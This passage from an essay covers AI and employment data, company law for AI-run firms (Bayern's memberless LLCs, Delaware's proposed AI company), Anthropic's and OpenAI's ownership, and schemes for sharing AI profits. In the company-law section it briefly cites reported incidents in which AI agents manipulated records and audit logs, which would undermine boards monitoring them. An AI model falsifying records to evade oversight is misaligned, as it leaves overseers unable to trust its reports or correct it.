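So far, few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in late 2026, described in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), found similar results. Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, while 12% of firms that don't use AI had cut staff. Of the AI users that cut staff, 9% said AI had played a major part, which is about 1% of all firms that use AI.

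Similar figures for the two groups don't prove that AI had no effect. Growing, well-run firms may adopt AI earlier, and they would have hired more people anyway. AI could then have reduced their hiring without pushing it below that of other firms.

Bonney and colleagues compared AI adopters in the Census data. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report AI-related job losses. After controlling for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between cuts and employees' own use of AI for tasks such as writing. This is what one would expect if job losses come mainly from stage two. It is a correlation, however, and firms already planning to shrink may also have been the keenest to reorganise around AI. The cuts were rare, at 2% of firms.

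Announced layoffs are a poor guide to how much work AI can do. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 that American companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and then rose to 20,992 in November. The count swings because employers' explanations for layoffs change with the news and the mood of investors, not because the work AI can do changes that quickly.

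Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others cut jobs to pay for AI before it can do the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said the money for those roles is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the jobs.

A count of layoffs also misses people whom firms never hire. Among employers in the OECD survey that had reduced staff because of AI, about seven in ten had paused hiring, according to the Russian trade site Sostav: 38% had only paused hiring and 31% had also dismissed people. Another 28% had only dismissed people. Hiring freezes would hurt young people most. Among employers that said AI played some role in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, while 9% said the opposite.

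Payroll data are consistent with this. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level. The study that Catalini and his co-authors cite found a smaller gap of 16%.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline in junior hiring. The newsletter Gradient Flow also lists higher interest rates, the post-pandemic reset, remote work and the technology slowdown, all of which overlap with the spread of AI. Software companies hired heavily when borrowing was cheap, and they would have needed fewer juniors afterwards even without ChatGPT. A better test would compare similar young workers inside the same firm, because interest rates affect the firm's whole payroll. If only the juniors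 in jobs that AI can do fell behind, AI would be the likelier cause. The test would still not be conclusive, because a firm that had over-hired junior programmers would show the same pattern.

AI's effect on employment looks small across the whole economy. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing American employment by about 11,000 jobs a month, which adds up to less than 0.1% of all jobs over a year. American call centres are an exception, with employment 39% below its earlier trend, though some of that work may have moved abroad.

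Other surveys find larger effects. S&P Global found that the share of firms worldwide reporting AI-related job losses over 12 months was five percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. The employment law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, and 28% reported cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025. But Littler's question included cuts made in anticipation of AI, and people who answer an employment law firm's survey are probably more likely than most to be thinking about dismissals.

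Automation layoffs may increase in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved them for downturns, when they have to cut costs anyway. If that pattern holds, surveys from years of growth would understate how much work firms could already do without staff. The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, too few to tell whether a downturn has begun.

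### Stage one, and what would show a move to stage two

Most firms in these surveys are at stage one or haven't reached it. Programming teams that let agents run and check the results afterwards are moving towards stage two, and a few tiny start-ups may already be there. None of the surveys identifies a firm at stage three, and the Census Bureau's figures could hardly include one, because they cover businesses with employees and a stage-three company has none.

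The question about using AI can't reveal the move from one to two either, since the invented software company would answer yes at both. Its accounts would show the change much more clearly:

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the Census question | Yes | Yes | Not in the survey |
| Sales per employee | $400,000 | $2 million | No employees |
| Paid to AI suppliers for each $1 of wages and fees | $0.05 | $1.20 | $14 |

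The measure in the last row is the hardest to distort by hiring freelancers or outsourcing work, as long as the firm counts those payments as wages. Few companies publish it. Statistical offices could ask firms for it, and for how many of their AI-made decisions take effect before a person sees them.

Among existing figures, the median length of an agent's turn would be a better sign of automation than the longest, because it reflects ordinary use. Another sign would be a widening gap in headcount between firms that use AI across many functions and similar firms that don't, especially if sales kept pace.

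Employers have been reasonably good at predicting whether they would adopt AI, but much worse at predicting how it would affect their staff. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but 14% reported a year later that it had. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction.

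## What company law requires of the people in charge

A firm can replace all its staff with AI agents, but a Delaware corporation or a British company can't replace its whole board, because the law requires at least one director to be human. This is partly why the invented software company still has five board members at stage three, when it has no employees.

### Directors and their duties

Shareholders elect directors to run a company or to oversee the managers who do. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, describes a director as a fiduciary, a person who holds power for someone else's benefit. Directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

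Suppose the software company's AI system proposes moving customers' accounting records to a new data host to save $600,000 a year. One director, a retired accountant, reads the two-page summary, asks the system whether the host is secure, gets a confident yes and votes in favour. Unless she secretly owned shares in the host, which would make her disloyal, a court could only ask whether reading two pages and asking one question was careful enough.

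### Why a person holds the seat

Delaware's rules matter most in the United States, because 68% of the 500 largest American companies were incorporated there in 2022. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. The British rule is looser, requiring at least one director who is "a natural person" but allowing companies to fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but it is not yet in force, according to *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a guide by the law firm Burness Paull.

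Neither rule sets a minimum of knowledge or working hours. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English judge disqualified a man on Sark who had been a director of more than 1,000 companies at once. The law hadn't prevented him from taking on those posts in the first place. Someone could likewise become the nominal director of many automated firms before a court disqualified them.

### Relying on an AI system's advice

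Delaware requires the board to manage the company or direct those who do, so directors may delegate daily work. They may rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its staff, and outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. It is unsettled whether they may rely on an AI system's advice in the same way. The system is neither an employee nor an expert "person", but its reports might count as company records.

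In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive and without reading the sale agreement. The court accepted that directors may rely on others in good faith, but not blindly. The accountant's two pages look uncomfortably similar, but she would probably pay no damages, because Delaware began in 1986 to let companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do.

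That waiver doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, and Delaware's courts treat a complete failure to monitor the company as disloyal. Their test, from the 1996 *Caremark* case, is whether directors made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

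The software company's board would have a reporting system, but the AI system being monitored would write the reports. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, raises this problem after recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. A board that paid an outside engineer to inspect the agents would learn more and be in a stronger position in court.

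English judges have gone further and required directors to understand the business. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 because of one trader in Singapore whose superiors had never properly questioned his reported profits. In the case that followed, *Re Barings (No 5)*, the judge disqualified three former directors. He held that directors must keep a sufficient understanding of the company's business and supervise the work they delegate. That is close to the standard an automated firm would need. But nobody tests directors' understanding when they are appointed, so the standard is mostly enforced after a company has collapsed.

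### When an agent signs a contract or causes harm

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract, and a company can't escape it merely because no person looked at the terms.

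Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

If thieves stole the software company's records from the new host and customers lost $3 million, the customers would likewise sue the company. Its shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits. They could sue the accountant on the company's behalf, but they would probably lose because of the waiver.

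An automated firm is harder to hold liable for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. Suppose an agent told customers that the host had passed a security audit when it hadn't. Fraud generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis points out that a company's knowledge and intent legally come from its employees, and warns that companies will become harder to hold liable as they hand employees' work to algorithms. The customers could still sue for breach of contract or carelessness, which don't require proof of intent, but a prosecutor might have no case.

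### When an AI system manages staff

When an AI system schedules, rates and dismisses people, the company that hired them is still their employer, as at Andon Market, and is responsible for what its software does. Under California rules in force since October 2025, employers may be liable even when an outside supplier uses automated decision tools on their behalf, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. They must also keep records of those decisions for at least four years.

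A company that supplies software may share liability with the firm that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

### Bayern's company without members

The rule about human directors applies to corporations. A limited liability company, or LLC, doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out who runs it, and they aren't personally responsible for its debts.

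The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that this flexibility could give software something close to legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, adopts an operating agreement that binds the LLC to follow a particular software system's decisions, transfers the system to the LLC, and then resigns. The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but no member remains to overrule the software.

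The last step is controversial. More than 20 states base their laws on a model act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The operating agreement can override this default, as Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. New York allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement.

Matt Scherer, a lawyer, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. Bayern has the stronger argument on the wording. But both are predicting how judges would read statutes written without software in mind, and a judge who found the result absurd might look for a way around the wording.

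Bayern describes fallbacks that don't need a memberless company. A founder could make two LLCs each other's only members and then resign from both. Or a founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no every time, so that the members could never interfere. Only one state would need to allow such an arrangement, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

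LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees that algorithms can lawfully control companies and finds this alarming. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A corporate identity would help them hide, and they could move quickly to another jurisdiction if their own tightened its rules. A company with no members also raises a question about income, since nobody would have a right to its profits.

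### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may soon allow AI agents to manage companies openly. The Delaware General Assembly's June draft of *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, for a 30-month trial under a state committee. Legislators could take up the draft when they return in January 2027.

Each AIC would have one owner, either a person or a Delaware company, and an AI agent as manager. The draft blocks Bayern's main route, because an AIC without an owner must dissolve, and one AIC can't own another. But the owner can be an ordinary LLC, so a memberless LLC might still own an AIC if Bayern is right and the committee allowed it.

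| Company form | Where the law requires a human being |
|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every seat on the board |
| British company | At least one seat on the board |
| LLC | Nowhere in management; Bayern and Scherer dispute whether it needs a member |
| Proposed Delaware AIC | A representative of the owner, who need not manage anything |

The draft also addresses the gap Diamantis describes. A court would presume that the AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The false claim about the security audit could then count as fraud by the company.

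Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is helping to develop the framework, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal form gives victims a defined entity to sue for damages. Critics say it would shield owners. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. State representative Frank Burns thinks it would encourage riskier models and sees it as a way for the state to raise more money from company registrations, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Fasken puts that income at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

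The draft is unclear about how strong the shield would be. One section frees owners from the company's debts if it had enough capital when the harm occurred. They lose that protection if they used the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or if they let it stray from its stated purpose when they knew or should have known. Another section requires owners to add money whenever the company's capital falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If the software company were an AIC with $2 million in assets, customers who had lost $3 million might recover $2 million or the full $3 million, depending on which section a judge put first.

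Fasken also reports the objection that an AI manager lacks the fear of dismissal, disgrace or prison that restrains human managers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) partly answer this in *How to Count AIs*. They propose a similar company, owned by people and run by AI systems, and expect those systems to respond to the threat of damages because they need the company's money to reach their goals. This works only if the systems plan far enough ahead to protect that money. Otherwise the pressure has to come from the owner, who will watch the agent more closely with $10 million at stake than with $50,000. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital.

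### Laws against AI personhood

Other states are moving the opposite way. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*), and a bill in Oklahoma has the same aim. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Public Radio Tulsa that companies shouldn't be able to shift the blame for accidents onto AI (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026).

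Bills in Missouri and Ohio go further. Missouri's would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Ohio's would also bar AI systems from managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

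A ban on AI personhood alone wouldn't stop Bayern's technique, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only determines what it does. Missouri's ban on AI managers comes closer, but it might not apply to a company formed in Delaware, and a Missouri company could appoint a human manager who approves whatever the software proposes.

### The oversight rule in Europe

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a person who understands the system. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

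The rule covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include biometrics, employment, education, credit, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure, along with AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. An EU amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rule for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products.

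Even then, a firm could comply on paper with an overseer who has stopped paying attention. Recruitment is on the list, and recruiters' attention slipped in Dell'Acqua's experiment. An inspector can check that the overseer is trained and that the stop button works, but would need something like planted errors to find out whether the overseer still notices mistakes.

Article 14 doesn't cover the accountant's vote, even if the software company operates in Europe, because choosing a data host isn't a high-risk use of AI. She could therefore approve the system's next proposal after reading another two pages.

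## Who owns AI companies and collects their profits

Company law determines who must sit on a board, but the profits go to the shareholders. Bayraktar cites Federal Reserve figures showing that, in the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of American households held 50.2% of the corporate and mutual fund shares owned by households, and the poorest half held 1.1%.

Suppose companies paid out an average of $10,000 per household, divided in proportion to those holdings.

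| Households by wealth | Portion of all shares | Payment per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.2% | $502,000 |
| Next 9% | 37.2% | $41,300 |
| Next 40% | 11.5% | $2,900 |
| Poorest half | 1.1% | $220 |

These holdings built up over decades, so they show who would collect AI profits today, not what AI has done to the distribution.

The labour share of business output fell from 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to 53% in the second, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One quarter's fall is weak evidence of a trend. But if one percentage point of income moved from wages to American shareholders, the richest tenth of households would receive about 87% of it before tax.

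### Pensions and index funds

The Federal Reserve counts pension rights separately. They spread ownership more widely because many people who own no shares have a workplace pension. Their gains from AI profits depend on the type of pension. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker owns the investments and keeps any rise in their value. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a pension based on salary and years of service. If that plan's AI shares double in value, the pension stays the same and the employer can pay less into the fund. Workers earn both kinds of pension through their jobs, so a worker who loses a job to AI also stops building a pension.

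Index funds buy every company in a market index, usually in proportion to its value. They make it easy for small savers to own shares in AI companies, but a household with $5,000 to invest still gets only $5,000 of shares.

Index investors also arrive late. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then private investors had already made large gains. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had invested about $1 billion since 2023 for a stake worth $14 billion. Index investors got part of the early gain indirectly, because Amazon and Google, which are in the main indexes, were early investors in Anthropic.

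### Who owns the developers

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each, about 8% of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration it filed in October, sets out several classes of stock that separate the right to profits from control. Members of the public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote. Through their own company, the seven founders hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

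The table below combines data from the registration, holdings from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and final prospectus figures from Lichtenberg's (2026) *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The founders' figures include some share options.

| Holder | Claim on profits | General shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
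| Seven founders | About 13% | About 61% |
| Buyers in the public sale | About 8% | About 8% |
| Staff, venture funds and others | About half | About 31% |

A trust with no claim on Anthropic's profits elects most of the company's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and staff together could overrule the trust.

Small investors have little of either right. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20% of the shares on sale were for them, which is less than 2% of the company. The last row of the table is hard to break down because Anthropic had to name only large holders and those selling shares. One investor is GIC, a wealth fund owned by the government of Singapore, which Asianet Newsable says has invested more than $4.5 billion. A public wealth fund therefore already has a claim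 on the profits of a leading AI developer.

OpenAI's ownership is less clear because it hasn't published a prospectus. According to a technology blog post, *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and appoints the board, while Microsoft holds 27%. Both figures are approximate because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would have diluted any shareholder who didn't buy more.

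The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but the public benefits from its stake in OpenAI only when it spends money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that created this stake only in October 2025, so that year's grants are a poor guide to later ones.

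Google develops its Gemini models inside a listed company, and its parent's shareholders own the models in the same way they own its search engine.

### One dollar through the supply chain

Suppose the invented software company spends a dollar on Claude through its Amazon cloud account. The dollar passes through four kinds of business: the application (the accounting software), the model (Claude), the cloud (Amazon's data centres) and the chips in those data centres.

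Amazon keeps a fee from Anthropic's sales through its cloud marketplace and passes on the rest. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. That increase alone equals about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in those six months, including direct sales.

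Anthropic spends slightly more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and, for the third quarter, The Tech Portal.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $2.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |
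| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.03 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but its operating result then worsened. Its loss before tax of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is mostly an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and when its value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion. A firm can have positive cash flow while making an operating loss, for instance by paying staff partly in shares.

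Much of Anthropic's spending goes back to the companies that resell its models. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon and Google therefore collect rent, fees and a share of any profit from a company whose models compete with theirs. Lichtenberg estimates their combined paper gain on their Anthropic shares at about $260 billion.

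Cloud providers in turn buy chips, many of them from Nvidia. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported net income of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. If 40 cents of the software company's dollar reached Nvidia, about 22 cents would be Nvidia's profit, while Anthropic would lose 3 cents on the same dollar. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, which lets them keep some of that margin.

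OpenAI expects to spend even more heavily on computing. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) describes a presentation in which the company forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure. That is about $1.02 for each dollar of revenue, before paying staff.

So far, the owners of model developers have made their money from rising share prices. Each Anthropic founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the company's offering, worth $280 million at $83 a share. Share prices depend on forecast profits. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, so it would need a profit of $55 billion a year to earn its owners 5%.

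### What would make the profits last

Economies of scale would favour the largest developers. Suppose a model costs $10 billion a year to train and 40 cents to run for each dollar of sales. A developer with $50 billion of sales spends 20 cents per dollar of sales on training and keeps 40 cents as profit. A rival with the same costs but $10 billion of sales spends a dollar on training for every dollar of sales, and loses 40 cents.

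Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would undo this advantage if they were nearly as good. Any cloud company could offer one for little more than the 40 cents it costs to run. The leading developers would have to cut their prices towards that level and could no longer recover the cost of training. Customers would gain, and some of the profits would shift to chip makers if cheaper AI led people to use more of it. Nvidia's margin would last as long as good chips stayed scarce, but rival chips or a slump in demand could end it.

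The other possible source of rent is lock-in. A firm that has built its agents around one model, and trained its staff to supervise them, would have to test everything again before switching. There is little evidence of strong lock-in among Anthropic's customers. They mostly pay for what they use, and five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which gives those five room to bargain. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

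Falling prices would hurt model developers quickly because their costs would fall more slowly than their revenue. Anthropic has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due within 12 months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If competition halved its prices and usage stayed the same, its revenue would halve but those payments would not change. Its $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover the gap for a while.

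### Know-how that a firm can own

An AI developer's profits are only part of the income that might become concentrated. AI could also change who owns the businesses that use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that no central planner could run an economy because people on the spot know things they can't pass on, such as a café manager's knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

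Their model uses the same theory of the firm as Hart's example of the car-body maker. A manager who owns the café can fall back on it if talks with the franchise company break down, so it's worth her while to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. If headquarters owns it, she has no such fallback and makes less effort. As long as only she has this knowledge, headquarters can't use the café well without her, and local ownership is better in the model.

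AI can turn that knowledge into something a firm can own, by learning from sales records, transcripts and recordings of experts at work. Headquarters can then hold both the café and the know-how, and gain from coordinating many cafés at once. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more in total when

g > 1 + 3a,

where g is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and a is the fraction of that effort's value that she could realise alone. If a is 0.1, any g above 1.3 is enough.

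Headquarters also has to keep up with the information. With n cafés, of which it can follow only k, the condition becomes

g > (n/k) × (1 + a(n + 1)/(n − 1)).

For 100 cafés, if a is still 0.1 and headquarters can follow 20 of them, g must exceed 5.5. If AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold falls to 1.1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

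The model compares total output, not the manager's pay. Once headquarters owns what she knows, she has less to bargain with.

The two economists' evidence is older than today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite so that central managers could choose what each one stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. These cases show that information technology can centralise decisions, but the claim that AI will centralise them further is a forecast.

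Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note several limits to their own argument. Rare situations leave few records to learn from, some decisions are too urgent to send to a distant centre, and law or public preference may keep people in charge. They expect the first limit to shrink as AI improves.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could move knowledge from headquarters to local owners, rather than the other way. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's local routines are often already in a manual, while the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains sit at headquarters. AI could give those skills to a restaurant owner, who would no longer need the franchise. This depends on wide access to good models, which Goldfarb thinks competition and open models could provide. In Ide and Talamàs's economic model, advanced AI makes firms larger and more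 productive but also more decentralised.

Profits could still be concentrated even if decisions were decentralised, however. Goldfarb gives the example of the many small sellers on Amazon's marketplace, who choose what to sell. They also pay Amazon to sell there, much as Anthropic does when it sells models through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such arrangements show cloud companies its prices and commercial terms, and that this information could help their competing products.

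### How much of an AI dollar people would spend

Concentrated ownership also affects the firms that need customers. Bayraktar estimates how much consumer spending follows when AI raises the value of shares by a dollar. The richest tenth of households own 87.4% of shares and everyone else owns 12.6%. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and that other households spend 7.5 cents. Combining them gives

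0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 = 1.6 cents.

This calculation combines shareholdings for households grouped by wealth with spending rates for households grouped by income, and the two groupings don't match. For example, a retired couple with a large portfolio and a small income belongs in the top wealth group but the bottom income group. It isn't obvious whether this makes the result too high or too low.

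Unequal ownership explains only part of the low figure. If every household held the same number of shares, the formula would give 6.8 cents, about four times as much. That is still little, because people spend only a small part of a rise in the value of their assets. A dollar of dividends might lead to more spending than a dollar of capital gains, because it arrives as income.

Bayraktar's view that the American economy is near the boundary between a good and a bad outcome also depends on his assumptions that each dollar of AI gains raises wages in general by half a cent and costs the most exposed workers 2.5 cents. With these figures, his model gives a shortfall of 0.4 cents. He describes both as inputs for testing the model, not as estimates. Over the ranges he tries, the result runs from a shortfall of 1.9 cents to a surplus of 1.6 cents.

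## Models that compare cash payments, individual shares and public funds

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked who would gain if automation kept shrinking the share of national income that goes to wages. He expected a few owners to become enormously rich and many other people to end up as their servants. He considered four responses. Unions or the law could keep wages high, though firms would then hire fewer people. The state could tax the rich and pay the poor, but high tax rates would discourage work and saving. The state could spread private property widely, for example by taxing large inheritances. Or the state could own much of the property itself and pay out the profits. Meade wanted to combine widespread private property with some state ownership.

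High wages are no answer for a firm without employees. Meade's other three answers resemble today's UBI, UBC and public wealth funds.

Six years before Meade's book, the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued in *The Capitalist Manifesto* that machines did most of the producing, so workers needed to own some of them. In *The New Capitalists* (1961), they proposed loans that people would use to buy shares and repay from the dividends. If someone borrows $10,000 at 5% to buy shares that pay 9% a year, the dividends repay the loan in about 17 years, and the borrower then owns the shares outright. If the shares pay only 4%, the dividends don't cover the interest.

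The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015) that as robots become cheaper and better substitutes for workers, they hold wages down, so people's incomes depend increasingly on whether they own part of the capital that replaces them. He favoured giving workers a stake in their employers. Receiving shares at stage one would have helped the 100 people at the invented software company, but by stage three the company has no employees to receive them.

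### Cash or capital

If a stake in capital is worth having, people could buy one with a cash payment. Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the older argument over whether to give poor people money or food stamps. They also rank schemes by how much control citizens would have over capital. Voluntary giving by the rich ranks lowest, since it gives citizens no control. UBC with "kill switches" ranks highest, since each owner could shut down particular machines, much as workers can now stop production by striking.

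The case for cash is that people's needs differ. Someone who owes money on a credit card at 20% interest gains more from repaying it than from owning shares that return 7%. People who received cash could still buy voting shares, bonds or a family farm, or they could buy no capital and rely on the next payment.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons a state might hand out capital anyway. People might save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living off their work. Concentrated ownership might harm everyone else, for instance if a few owners of self-replicating drones gained undue political power. And a large investor can do some things more cheaply than millions of small ones, such as buying into private companies or casting votes in a common interest.

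These reasons support different schemes. Poor saving decisions justify limits on selling shares but don't require state ownership. Economies of scale favour a public fund over individual accounts. Only the harm to others justifies stopping a careful saver from selling, because even if every seller gets a fair price, the buyers may end up with power over people who never sold.

Growiec and colleagues argue that UBC holdings must be impossible to transfer or accumulate, because otherwise richer people would buy them up and the scheme would stop reducing inequality. But owners then couldn't sell their shares to pay off a debt or start a business. They would have only the income from the shares and any voting rights the scheme grants.

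### How each scheme pays as the economy changes

In this example, an economy has a GDP of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The state wants to give citizens 12 in total. It can pay cash that rises with prices, pay cash that rises with GDP, or give citizens 30% of all capital, which earns 12. AI then doubles GDP to 200 and raises the capital share from 40% to 70%, while prices stay the same. The last column shows what happens if the returns on capital then halve.

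| | Before | After AI | After AI, if returns halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 200 | 130 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 140 | 70 |
| Cash tied to prices | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cash tied to GDP | 12 | 24 | 15.6 |
| Citizens' stake of 30% of capital | 12 | 42 | 21 |

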